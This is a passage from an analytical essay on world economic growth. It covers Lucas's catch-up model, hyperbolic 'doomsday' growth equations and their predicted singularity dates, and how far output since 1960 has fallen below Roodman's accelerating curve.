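*Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century* (Lucas 2000) offers an explanation, requiring no change at the frontier, for why catch-up would be negative for decades, turn positive and eventually fade. The economist Robert Lucas simulated a simplified version of an earlier model by Robert Tamura, in which technology spreads from country to country.

The simulation starts in 1800, when every country has the same low income and none is growing. One country then begins to industrialise, and its income per person grows by 2% a year for ever. Incomes in the other countries stay the same until they begin to grow too. Some begin each year, and most have begun by the end of the twentieth century.

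A country that has started grows faster the further it is behind the leader. Its income rises each year by the factor:

1.02 × (leader's income / its own income)^0.025

If the leader is twice as rich, the follower grows by about 3.8% a year. At first, a country that starts in 1900, when the leader is seven times as rich, grows by about 7% a year, and one that starts in 1950 grows by nearly 10%. The rate falls to the leader's 2% as the gap closes. The extra growth comes from adopting what the leader already knows, so it is larger when there is more left to adopt.

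At first, world growth in this model is close to zero because almost everyone lives in a stagnant country. It rises as the leader's share of output grows and as more countries start growing, each faster than those before it. It peaks in the late twentieth century, when many large countries have started growing but are still far behind the leader. After that, fewer countries are left to start, the followers slow down as they approach the leader, and world growth gradually falls back to 2%. Lucas's model covers income per person, so population growth must be added to get total growth. Roodman cites the model as one source for the expectation that world growth will converge to 2.5% a year or less.

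The model matches the broad pattern. World output per person grew by 3.0% a year in the 1960s, faster than in any decade since, and late starters in East Asia grew faster than Britain or the United States ever had. The decades after the peak fit less well. The model predicts that world growth would decline gently towards 2% from above, but it fell to 1.4% in the 1980s and 1.3% in the 1990s, below the American rate, and then rose to 2.3% in the 2000s.

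Part of the trouble is that countries in Lucas's model never stop catching up once they have begun, while real countries sometimes do, most clearly the Soviet bloc in the 1990s. Lucas also fixed the leader's growth at 2%, but it has been 1.3% since 2000. Catch-up has risen recently partly because a slower leader is easier to gain on. His mechanism arguably describes the years since 2000 better than the years just before he wrote.

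### A world of two blocs

A simple example shows how much this mechanism can change the world growth rate while the frontier's growth stays steady. Suppose there are two blocs with constant populations, and the follower bloc has four times as many people as the frontier bloc. Income per person starts at 1 in both. The frontier grows by 2% a year throughout, while the follower stagnates for a century and then grows according to Lucas's rule.

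In year 0 the frontier produces a fifth of world output, so the world grows by 0.2 × 2% = 0.4%.

| Year | Frontier income | Follower income | Frontier growth (%) | Follower growth (%) | Follower's share of output (%) | World growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 80 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 60 | 0.8 |
| 99 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 36 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 36 | 3.8 |
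| 120 | 10.8 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 55 | 3.7 |
| 150 | 19.5 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 70 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 52.5 | 44.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 77 | 2.3 |

For the first century neither bloc's growth rate changes, but world growth triples because the growing bloc makes up a rising share of the total. Then the follower starts growing, and world growth jumps to 3.8%. It stays near that level for about twenty years because the follower's rising share of the world economy offsets its slowing growth. Eventually the slowdown outweighs the rising share, and world growth falls to 2.3% by year 200.

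Someone in year 110 who had only the world figures would see that the growth rate had risen nearly tenfold, and might reasonably fit an accelerating curve to it. In year 150 the same person would be looking for a problem at the frontier, although nothing there had changed. The growth rate jumps suddenly in year 100 because the example has just two blocs. With many countries starting to grow at different dates, as in Lucas's simulation, the rise is gradual.

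The example can't explain all of the historical acceleration. It assumes a frontier growing at 2% a year, whereas before 1820 the richest countries were growing by a fraction of a percent. It doesn't explain how they reached 2% or why they then stayed near it. It also leaves out the rise in world population growth, which added a full point to world growth after 1950. But it does make it less surprising that growth peaked at about the time when Europe, Japan and then other parts of Asia were adopting American methods.

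### Whether the present rate can last

If world growth has been steady since the 1970s because its components happened to offset each other, there is no strong reason to expect the steady rate to continue. World population grew by 0.9% a year between 2019 and 2025. Adding the recent American per-person growth rate of 1.3% gives 2.2%, so keeping world growth at 3.4% would take 1.2 points of catch-up, more than in any period in the table. If population growth fell to 0.5% and nothing else changed, it would take 1.6 points.

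There is still room for catch-up growth. Average world income is less than a third of American income, and closing that gap would take more than 120 years if world income grew 0.9 percentage points a year faster than American income. According to Our World in Data, average incomes are below $1,000 a year in the poorest countries and over 50 times higher in rich countries.

But the source of the catch-up would have to change. Under Lucas's rule, a country that climbs from a tenth of the leader's income to a third of it slows from about 8% growth a year to less than 5%, and China has already made much of that climb. Keeping the world's catch-up rate where it is would require fast growth to spread to countries that are still far behind, many of them in Africa and South Asia. Their economies are so small that even rapid growth would add little to the world total at first. By Lucas's rule, a country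 with a fiftieth of the leader's income should be growing by more than 12% a year. The poorest countries aren't growing nearly that fast, so in his terms they haven't started catching up, and the model is little help in predicting when a particular country will.

World growth could also stay near 3.4% if American growth per person returned to 2%, population growth fell to 0.5%, and catch-up kept adding its present 0.9 points. If American growth did not recover and catch-up faded, world growth would slip towards 2%. Either way, sixty years without acceleration are poor evidence that some force is holding world growth at its present rate. They are better evidence of such a force at the frontier, where growth has stayed within a narrower range for much longer, although the last two decades there have been unusually slow.

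## The equation of accelerating growth and the dates it predicts

World growth has been roughly level since 1970, partly because slower population growth and faster catch-up growth happened to offset each other. The long acceleration before then looks more regular. Over many centuries the growth rate rose with the size of the population and the economy, and several authors have described that rise with a single equation. The equation's solution reaches infinity at a date that can be calculated from two numbers.

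### The equation and its solution

Let y be the size of the economy and t the time in years. The equation is:

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

The left side is the rate at which output rises, s is a constant, and B is the scale effect, which measures how strongly growth increases with size. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate:

growth rate = s · y^B

If B is 0, y^B equals 1 however large the economy is, so the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles each time the economy doubles in size. If B is 0.5, the growth rate rises by about 41% with each doubling.

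To find output at any date, collect the y terms on one side and integrate, writing y₀ for output at the start:

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

When B is 1, this means that 1/y falls by the same amount every year. A straight line that slopes downwards reaches zero sooner or later, and when 1/y is zero, y is infinite. For other positive values of B, y^(−B) falls in a straight line instead, with the same result. Solving for y gives:

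y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

Output becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = y₀^(−B) / (s·B). The growth rate at the start, g, is s·y₀^B, so y₀^(−B) equals s/g. The constant s then cancels out:

years until infinity = 1 / (B × g)

For an economy growing by 3% a year, the equation predicts infinite output in 1 / (B × 0.03) years. That is about 61 years with B = 0.55, Roodman's estimate for GWP, and about 33 years with B = 1.

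Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B and divides the time left before the predicted singularity by the same number. Each doubling therefore takes 68% as long as the one before if B is 0.55, and half as long if B is 1.

| Doubling | Growth rate at start, B = 0.55 (%) | Years taken | Growth rate at start, B = 1 (%) | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0 | 19.2 | 3 | 16.7 |
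| 2nd | 4.4 | 13.1 | 6 | 8.3 |
| 3rd | 6.4 | 9.0 | 12 | 4.2 |
| 4th | 9.4 | 6.1 | 24 | 2.1 |
| 5th | 13.8 | 4.2 | 48 | 1.0 |

The time left before the predicted date is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so an economy that starts at 3% reaches 30% when a tenth of that time remains, whatever B is. Explosive growth would begin after about 55 of the 61 years, or 30 of the 33. A smaller B delays the end point but doesn't remove it, and at B = 0.1 the economy would have 333 years left.

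The formula gives a fixed date only if the economy stays on the curve. If growth stays at 3%, the predicted date is always 61 years away. World growth was 3.8% a year in the early 1970s, so with B = 0.55 the formula would have predicted in 1975 that output would become infinite in 2023. With growth at 3%, the same formula in 2026 gives 2087. Roodman's median date of 2047 is earlier because he fitted his curve to 12,000 years of output, and the curve implies a growth rate of roughly 6.5% for 2019, about twice the actual rate.

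### Friday 13 November 2026

The best-known date of this kind is for population and comes from *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960). Fruit flies in a milk bottle breed more slowly as the bottle fills, because they compete for food and space. Unlike the flies, people can talk and so form coalitions, and *Doomsday* suggested that a large enough coalition acts like a single player in a game against nature. More people might then make life safer and population growth faster.

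To test this, the three engineers collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted the hyperbolic equation to them. The result was:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The typical error was about 7%. In the notation used above, B is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the number of people. The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, a Friday in 2026, but the margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way, too wide to identify a particular day.

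Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that the date was also stable. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But when extended backwards, the equation puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

The table compares the formula with later population figures, mostly from the United Nations, as given in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993). The actual growth rate for the 1990s is the World Bank figure given earlier.

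| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's growth over next ten years (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

For thirty years, world population was 6% to 13% higher than the doomsday formula predicted. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern's SciTechDaily article, *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says population began to fall below it in about 1993. Actual and predicted population were very close by then, so the small difference between the two accounts probably comes from using different population estimates.

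After that the gap widened quickly. The formula gave 6.8 billion people for October 1999, when the world actually reached six billion, and more than 25 billion for 2020. When the predicted day came last month, about 8.3 billion people were alive, according to a Slovenian news article, *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*. The formula gave that number for 2004.

The growth rates in the table depart from the formula earlier than the totals do. In the 1980s population grew by 1.8% a year, while the formula required 2.4%. Population had moved ahead of the formula in the 1960s, and that lead hid the shortfall in the totals for more than a decade. The same can happen with output, so growth rates are a better place than totals to look for the end of acceleration.

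Critics had expected a quicker failure. According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* two years after the paper that the forecast would set a record for how soon events proved it unreliable. Demographers also pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop. This is a weak test of the equation. On the doomsday curve each doubling takes about half of the time left, so the doubling time would not have dropped to nine months until 2025, when there would have been about 120 billion people. The equation failed some thirty years before that, as birth rates fell.

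### How more people could bring faster growth

Von Foerster and colleagues did not explain how coalitions of people speed up growth. Kremer supplied an economic mechanism, which has three parts.

He began with a property of ideas that economists call nonrivalry. Only one farmer can use a particular plough at a time, but any number can use the design. Inventing it costs the same whether ten people or ten million go on to copy it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Writing A for the level of technology, p for population and c for how inventive each person is:

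growth rate of technology = c · p

Kremer then assumed that land is fixed. When more people work the same land, each produces less, so output per person rises with technology and falls with population:

output per person = A / p^(1−α)

Here 1 − α is land's share in production, and Kremer regarded a third as a generous estimate.

The last part is the economist Thomas Malthus's theory that population grows when people have more than they need to sustain themselves and shrinks when they have less. Output per person therefore keeps returning to the same subsistence level. If land's share of output is a third and technology improves by 1%, population has to rise by 3% to bring output per person back to where it started.

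Putting the three together:

growth rate of population = 3 × growth rate of technology = 3c · p

The growth rate of population is proportional to its size, which is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. Because output per person doesn't change, total output is proportional to population and follows the same equation. This is the ideas feedback loop, in which more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output supports more people.

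The Russian anthropologist Andrey Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, illustrates this acceleration with a population that grows from 10 million to 100 million. Supporting ten times as many people takes roughly ten times the technology. There are also ten times as many potential inventors, each building on ten times as much knowledge, so technology advances a hundred times as fast in absolute terms. The number of people added each year also rises a hundredfold.

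The loop still accelerates growth if ideas get harder to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the same effort makes less proportional difference as technology advances, and B falls from 1 to about two-thirds.

Kremer also found parameter values that fit both the ancient acceleration and modern steady growth. With these values, the number of inventions rises slightly more than in proportion to population, with an exponent of 6/5, and existing technology helps further invention with an exponent of 2/5. Under Malthusian conditions, these exponents give B = 1. If population instead grows by 1% a year regardless of output, they give steady technological growth of 2% a year. The acceleration could therefore have ended because more output stopped leading to more people, without any change in how people come up with ideas. Kremer chose the exponents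 to produce these results, so they show that one theory can cover both periods but don't test whether the theory is right.

He did find evidence against the rival theory that technology speeds up its own growth and population has no effect. For that theory to reproduce the historical acceleration, each doubling of technology would have to make its growth rate eight times as high. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the war, but its growth rate did not rise by anything close to that much.

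### Kremer's two tests

Kremer tested the theory on a population series from one million BC to 1990. He compared the growth rate in each of 37 periods with the population at the start of the period. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, and this relationship accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The pattern also appears before the industrial era. Population grew less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and 0.073% a year between the years 1 and 1600.

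To estimate B, he let the exponent vary instead of fixing it at 1. With data through 1960, which leaves out the years when falling birth rates had begun to matter, he obtained 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, so anything from about 1.0 to 1.4 is plausible. Extending the data through 1980 lowered the estimate to 1.03. Both estimates give more weight to longer periods. When he weighted all periods equally, he obtained 0.91 with data through 1960 and 1.43 with data through 1980. He advised taking the estimates "with a grain of salt", and the ancient population figures behind them are open to dispute. The estimates suggest that B is roughly 1, but they don't establish whether it is above or below 1.

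A long series of world data can't rule out that something else drove both population and technology. Kremer therefore looked for isolated regions to compare. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas at the end of the ice age flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If all of them began with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more people, so they should have had more ideas and advanced faster.

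| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | 0 |

By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, and Australia's hunter-gatherers had boomerangs and spear-throwers. The Tasmanians had neither of those tools and could not make fire. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. Kremer calculated that if a region's size had no effect on its technology, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

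This is better evidence for the mechanism than the long series, because a worldwide trend can't explain why the regions differ. But there are only five cases, and they differed in more than land area. Good farmland and useful plants and animals would also support more people, with or without more inventors.

The model fits the ranking of the regions better than their population densities. To reach the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer had to make the effect of population on growth more than six times as strong as in his regressions. Even then, the model predicted only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimated figure. He suggested that the gap might come from differences in land quality, errors in the ancient figures, or the simplicity of the model. The regional comparison therefore supports the claim that more people brought faster progress, but it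 is little help in measuring B.

### Fits to world output and their dates

The date at which the curve reaches infinity depends heavily on the data and the value of B. Two researchers who fitted curves to Maddison's estimates of GWP got dates about 33 years apart.

Korotayev used the estimates for the years 1 to 1973 and found:

GWP in billions of dollars = 17,355,487 / (2005.56 − year)²

This formula reaches infinity on Saturday 23 July 2005, and he suggested that von Foerster and colleagues could have announced that date if they had had Maddison's data. The bracket is squared, so 1/B is 2 and B is 0.5, close to Roodman's estimate.

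The formula accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the data, but output in 1973 was so much larger than in antiquity that a curve can achieve this by matching the modern figures, even if it misses the ancient ones badly. For the year 1, the formula gives an output of about $4 billion. Kremer's table has 170 million people alive then, and at Maddison's subsistence level of $400 each they would have produced $68 billion.

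Korotayev's own theory explains the miss. It divides output into what people need to survive, which rises in proportion to population, and a surplus. Surplus per person also rises in proportion to population, so total surplus rises with the square of population. His formula describes only the surplus, which was a small part of output until recent centuries.

The squared relationship also helps to reconcile Kremer's B of about 1, which is measured on population, with Roodman's 0.55, which is measured on output. If output rises with the square of population, it grows twice as fast as population does, and doubling output takes only a 41% rise in population. A scale effect of 1 on population is therefore equivalent to a scale effect of 0.5 on output.

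Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, assumed that B is 1, which implies that 1/GWP falls in a straight line. Maddison's figures fit such a line fairly closely between 1000 and 1955, and the line reaches zero in 1972. After about 1955 the data depart from the line, and Nielsen describes world growth since then as approximately exponential.

World output grew faster in the 1950s and 1960s than in any other period on record, but it still fell below its curve. That curve reaches infinity in 1972, which requires growth of about 8% a year by 1960, and actual growth was 5%. Regions left their own curves at different times. Western Europe's curve reaches infinity in 1929, and the region's growth began to fall short between 1900 and 1910. Asia's reaches infinity in 2040, and Asian output rose above it for a time after 1950.

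In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) fitted curves to population data up to 1998. The simplest curve reached infinity in 2078. They then added waves that get shorter as the predicted date approaches, an idea from the physics of materials that break under stress, and the best fit moved to 2056. To test this date, they repeated the fit with a few observations removed or added. Seven of the eight versions gave dates within ten years of 2052, and the eighth, with data ending in 1970, gave a clearly different one.

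The agreement between the dates for population, output and share prices, which they considered remarkable, is weaker than it looks. For GWP they tried 2040, 2050 and 2060 and found that each fitted satisfactorily, so output is consistent with 2052 but also with earlier and later dates. Their date of 2053 for the Dow Jones share index comes from the best of the five fits that remained after they had discarded most of the others for implausible settings.

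*Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (Nielsen, 2015) casts doubt on the idea that history has always pointed to one date. Nielsen found three periods of hyperbolic population growth: 10,000 to 500 BC, AD 500 to 1200, and 1400 to 1950. On his figures, growth on the first path would reach infinity around AD 100, on the second around 2013, and on the third around 2037.

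If that is right, population had already followed one curve toward infinity and then fallen away from it. Growth slowed between 500 BC and AD 500, then began to accelerate again along a much flatter curve. This would be a precedent for reading the present slowdown as a pause, though the earlier pause lasted a thousand years. The evidence is weak, since population estimates for the year 1 differ from their average by about 30%, and those for earlier dates are less reliable.

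| Fit | Quantity | Years of data | B | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | population | 1–1958 | 1.01 | 2026 |
| Nielsen | population | 1400–1950 | 1 (assumed) | 2037 |
| Johansen and Sornette | population | 0–1998 | 0.74 | 2052 |
| Nielsen | GWP | 1000–1955 | 1 (assumed) | 1972 |
| Korotayev | GWP | 1–1973 | 0.5 | 2005 |
| Roodman | GWP | 10,000 BCE–2019 | 0.55 | 2047 |

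For output, the fits that include later data predict later dates, as we would expect if growth has stopped following the curve, because each extra decade without acceleration moves the predicted date later. The pattern is less consistent for population. The fit with data up to 1998 gives the latest date, but Nielsen's, which stops in 1950, gives a later date than the 1960 forecast, which used data up to 1958.

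### What the authors took infinity to mean

Equations in physics often have singularities, points where they stop giving a finite answer. Physicists usually conclude that such an equation omits something that becomes important near the singularity. A growth equation might omit the length of a pregnancy, the supply of land or the time it takes to build a factory. We cannot tell from the singularity date how much earlier the equation will fail, or what will happen after it does.

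Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. To prevent this, they ended their paper by proposing a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time, or just over two children per family. The global birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level without any such mechanism.

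It is harder to say how seriously they meant the date. Kremer thought they were "presumably" joking. MacEachern, who worked from von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, points out that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never publicly admitted to a trick. Von Foerster wrote a withering reply to a critical letter in *Science*, then had to revise it in a hurry when he learned that the letter was a joke.

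Kremer's simple model predicts an infinite population in a finite time, but he did not expect this to happen. He used the model only as an approximation for the centuries when Malthus's theory held. In his fuller model, people cannot have children fast enough to keep up with technology, so incomes rise, and population growth falls once income passes a certain level.

Roodman's fitted equation predicts infinite output, which he takes as a sign of where the economy is heading. Output might rise enormously, or it might collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. Either way, he thinks the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

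Johansen and Sornette gave the date the most weight. They compared it to the end of a coin's spin on a table. In the idealised equations, the coin rattles faster and faster, infinitely often, before it stops. Friction makes a real coin settle slightly earlier. Population growth peaked around 1970, about 80 years before their date. Because that gap is only 4% of the 2,000 years they studied, they read the peak as a similar early settling and concluded that humanity had already entered the transition to a new regime. They suggested that this regime might be a long depression, a balance with nature, or a fresh acceleration after people settle other planets.

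On this reading, the slowdown confirms the theory, but continued acceleration would have confirmed it too. The list of possible regimes also includes almost any future. The 1960 forecast was less cautious, so people could see that it had failed.

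## How far output has fallen below the accelerating curve since 1960

The 1960 population forecast could be checked when its date arrived, but the dates forecast for output are mostly still ahead. For now, a test has to measure how far output has strayed from the curve and whether the gap is larger than normal historical variation. Most fitted curves can't be used for the second comparison because they leave out chance, but Roodman's model includes it. On his preferred estimates, world output grew in the 2010s at a little over half the rate the curve required. Growth was far above his curve in the 1960s and dropped below it only in the 1980s.

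### Adding chance to the equation

Roodman's preferred series has 36 entries from 10,000 BCE to 2019, 24 of which are earlier than 1800. For the centuries before 1500, Maddison estimated average income only for the years 1 and 1000. Roodman filled the gaps by assuming income rose and fell with population. As a result, average income in his series dips from $551 to $541 over the century of the Black Death, although historians think incomes in Europe rose after the plague.

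The model adds two terms to the hyperbolic equation:

yearly change in output = s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y + random shock

Y is output, and the first term is the accelerating growth described earlier. The second is steady losses, such as tools wearing out or people forgetting skills, which Roodman estimates at only a few thousandths of a percent a year. The third is shocks such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Their typical size, as a percentage of output, rises with the square root of the growth rate on the curve, so they are larger in a fast-growing economy.

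In this model, growth depends on the level of output, so a plague that halves output also slows later growth. Kremer's method, least squares, treats each deviation from the curve as a separate error that doesn't affect later growth. Roodman compared the two methods on artificial histories he generated with B set to 0.552. His estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05 around the true value, compared with 0.14 for least squares. The comparison shows that his method works well if the model is right, but it doesn't test whether the model is right.

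To fit the model, he takes each pair of neighbouring entries, such as 1700 and 1820. Given output in 1700 and trial values for B and the other parameters, the model gives a probability for every possible level of output in 1820, including the one in the table. He does this for all 35 pairs and searches for the parameters that make the whole sequence most probable. The oldest entries count about a third as much as the newest.

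### Why the explosion survives

Starting from output in 2019, Roodman's fitted model gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite, although Roodman had hoped that including randomness would make infinite output possible instead of inevitable.

The reason is easiest to see with the quantity Y^(−B), which falls to zero in a straight line on the pure hyperbolic curve. Shocks make the line jagged. In the preferred fit, the line was about 28 years from zero in 2019. The steady fall accumulates, while the shocks partly cancel each other and shrink as the line nears zero. Over those 28 years, the shocks typically add up to about a fifth of the remaining distance, which is enough to move the date when the line reaches zero by several years but not to reverse the fall.

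Output would leave the accelerating curve permanently only if it fell so low that losses outweighed growth. In the preferred fit, that happens below about $69 million a year, roughly what 170,000 people would produce at subsistence. Output in 2019 was a million times larger.

Luck matters more if the simulation starts in 10,000 BCE, which gives a median explosion year of 1527. Of twenty simulated histories in Roodman's essay, one explodes before 3000 BCE and some still haven't by 5000 CE. When he starts a million years ago, the chance of never exploding is 98%, because output then was so low that losses outweighed gains. Perhaps our ancestors were very lucky, or perhaps a single equation can't describe growth both before and after people had language. Either way, he regards the model as substantially incomplete, and he prefers the series that starts in 10,000 BCE.

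### How the estimates move with the data

The preferred estimate of B is 0.55 (standard error 0.05), and the median explosion year is 2047 (standard error 8 years). Roodman also fitted the model to three other versions of the series. The last column below is a rough calculation from his results, with the years left until the explosion equal to 1 / (B × growth rate).

| Series starts | Figures after 1950 | B | Median explosion year | Growth implied for 2019 (%) |
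|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 BCE | every year | 0.43 | 2073 | 4.3 |
| 1 million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 | 7.2 |
| 1 million BCE | every year | 0.52 | 2060 | 4.7 |

A model with constant growth fits far worse in all four versions. This is expected because growth in the series speeds up over thousands of years, and it is little evidence about the period since 1950.

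Using ten-yearly instead of yearly figures brings the projected explosion forward by 19 to 26 years. Roodman prefers ten-yearly figures because output may swing around a trend, growing more slowly after a boom and faster after a slump. In yearly data, these swings would look like a tendency for growth to fall when output is high, which would bias the estimate of B downward. The argument is sensible, but the yearly figures also contain much of the evidence that recent growth has been steady.

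Errors in the ancient figures matter much less. When he raised or lowered every entry by its margin of error, which changed the oldest by a factor of 2.7, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. Recent data affect the date more. With the preferred series cut off in 2000, B is 0.595 and the median date is 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved the median date to 2047, so the predicted explosion was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019.

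### Where each observation ranks

Roodman reports that actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE. The simulated histories differ enormously by modern times because some have already exploded. A large error in recent decades therefore hardly changes the percentile of actual output.

A stricter test is to use the model to predict each output figure from the one before it. Given output in 1960, for example, the model gives a range of possible outputs for 1970, and the actual figure falls at some percentile of that range. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 and show no pattern over time.

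Roodman shows these ranks in a chart. The table approximates them from his preferred estimates and his data, and they could be off by a few points. Growth is the average yearly rate since the previous entry, which is 1700 for the 1820 figure.

| Year | Growth, model's median (%) | Growth, actual (%) | Approximate percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 66 |
| 1870 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 74 |
| 1913 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 98 |
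| 1940 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 87 |
| 1950 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 28 |
| 1960 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 95 |
| 1970 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 92 |
| 1980 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 67 |
| 1990 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 44 |
| 2000 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 35 |
| 2010 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 35 |
| 2019 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 23 |

This pattern matches Roodman's description of his chart, in which the ranks climb from 1820 to 1913 and then fall at every step from 1960 on. The model's median growth rate quadruples between the 1950s and the 2010s while the actual rate gradually declines, and the two rates cross in the 1980s.

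The ranks pass his formal test for even spread, although he warns that 35 observations may be too few to reveal a problem. They fail his test for a pattern over time, since chance alone would produce so strong a link between one rank and the next only 0.7% of the time. With yearly data after 1950, the model fails both tests.

One weakness of the table is that its estimates already use data up to 2019. Roodman therefore ran a second version in which he fitted the model only to the data before each observation. For 1820, he used figures up to 1700, and actual output was at the 95th percentile. Output in 1870 and 1913 also ranked above the 90th percentile, even though the model's data by then included the early industrial revolution. Roodman describes the observations since 1960 as low in the paper, but in the essay he picks out only the four since 1990.

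A single rank at the 95th percentile is not extraordinary. The abstract of an earlier version of Roodman's paper puts the odds of a surprise as large as the nineteenth-century surge, in either direction, at about one in ten. The runs are harder to attribute to chance, because if the model were right, any given three observations would all land above the 90th percentile only once in a thousand times.

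### Why the test is lenient about recent growth

Output in the 2010s ranked at the 23rd percentile, which is unremarkable, even though actual growth was 2.8 percentage points a year below the model's median. The rank is mild despite this wide gap because the model's random shocks are large.

At the level of output in 2019, the preferred estimates imply that annual growth has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so in an ordinary year output might grow by 16% or shrink by 4%. In Roodman's data, annual growth since 1990 has ranged only from −0.7% in 2009 to 5.8% in 2010, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Even the fit with yearly data implies a standard deviation of nearly 5 points.

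Roodman says that he chose the form of the shocks for mathematical convenience, and warns that it may misstate how random economic history has been. In this form, shocks get larger as the curve's growth rate rises. Because that rate has risen so much since 1960, the model also predicts a much more turbulent economy, which hasn't appeared either. The predicted turbulence makes slow decades look like ordinary bad luck.

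If each year's growth were independent of other years' and varied as much as it has since 1990, average growth over nine years would rarely be more than a percentage point from its expected value. A shortfall of 2.8 points would be almost impossible. This somewhat overstates the case, because slowdowns can last for decades, which yearly variation doesn't capture. Still, the ranks probably understate the recent misfit.

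### The size of the shortfall

There is a simpler way to estimate what growth should have been. In Roodman's table, output rose from $8.4 trillion in 1960 to $73.6 trillion in 2019, a factor of 8.8. With B = 0.55, the growth rate should have risen by:

8.8^0.55 = 3.3

On the accelerating curve, growth should have more than tripled, from 5.0% a year in the 1960s to about 16.5% in 2019, far above any rate on record. Actual growth averaged 3.6% a year from 2010 to 2019 and was 2.9% in 2019.

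That comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because the 1960s were a boom. On the fitted curve, growth at the 1960 level of output was only about 2.2%, and tripling it gives roughly 7%. The explosion date gives a similar answer. If output is to become infinite in 2047, growth in 2019 has to be:

1 / (0.55 × 28) = 6.5%

Both figures are rough, and they differ slightly because the 7% is an average over all the paths output might take, including the luckiest, while the median date describes a typical path. Actual growth was about half of either. The fits to yearly data give smaller shortfalls, since they imply 2019 growth of 4.3% or 4.7%, but even those rates exceed the actual average for the 2010s.

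The gap in output depends on the year the comparison starts. The next table compares actual 2019 output, $73.6 trillion, with what it would have been if output had followed the preferred fit's median path from its actual level in each starting year.

| Starting year | Model's median for 2019 ($ trillion) | Actual output compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 50 | 47% above |
| 1970 | 110 | 33% below |
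| 1980 | 148 | 50% below |
| 1990 | 135 | 45% below |
| 2000 | 111 | 33% below |
| 2010 | 94 | 22% below |

Measured from 1960, output is still ahead of the curve after nearly sixty years without acceleration, because the slower decades since the 1960s boom have not used up the lead it created. Measured from 1980, after the boom, output reached only half of the predicted level. Both results are correct, but the second is more useful for judging whether growth is still accelerating, since the first mostly reflects the boom. The figures also understate the shortfall, because Roodman fitted the curve to data that included the slow decades. A curve fitted only to the years before 1980 would probably have risen more steeply.

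The fit did not use data from after 2019, so later years provide a small test of it. The median path rises by a little over 50% between 2019 and 2025. At the World Bank's average growth rate of 2.9% a year, output rose by 19%, which leaves it about 23% below the path. A rough calculation puts this outcome between the 15th and 20th percentiles, lower than any rank in the earlier table. The pandemic accounts for part of the gap, and six years is a short time, but growth did not move back towards the curve after the pandemic ended.

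### Population and output per person

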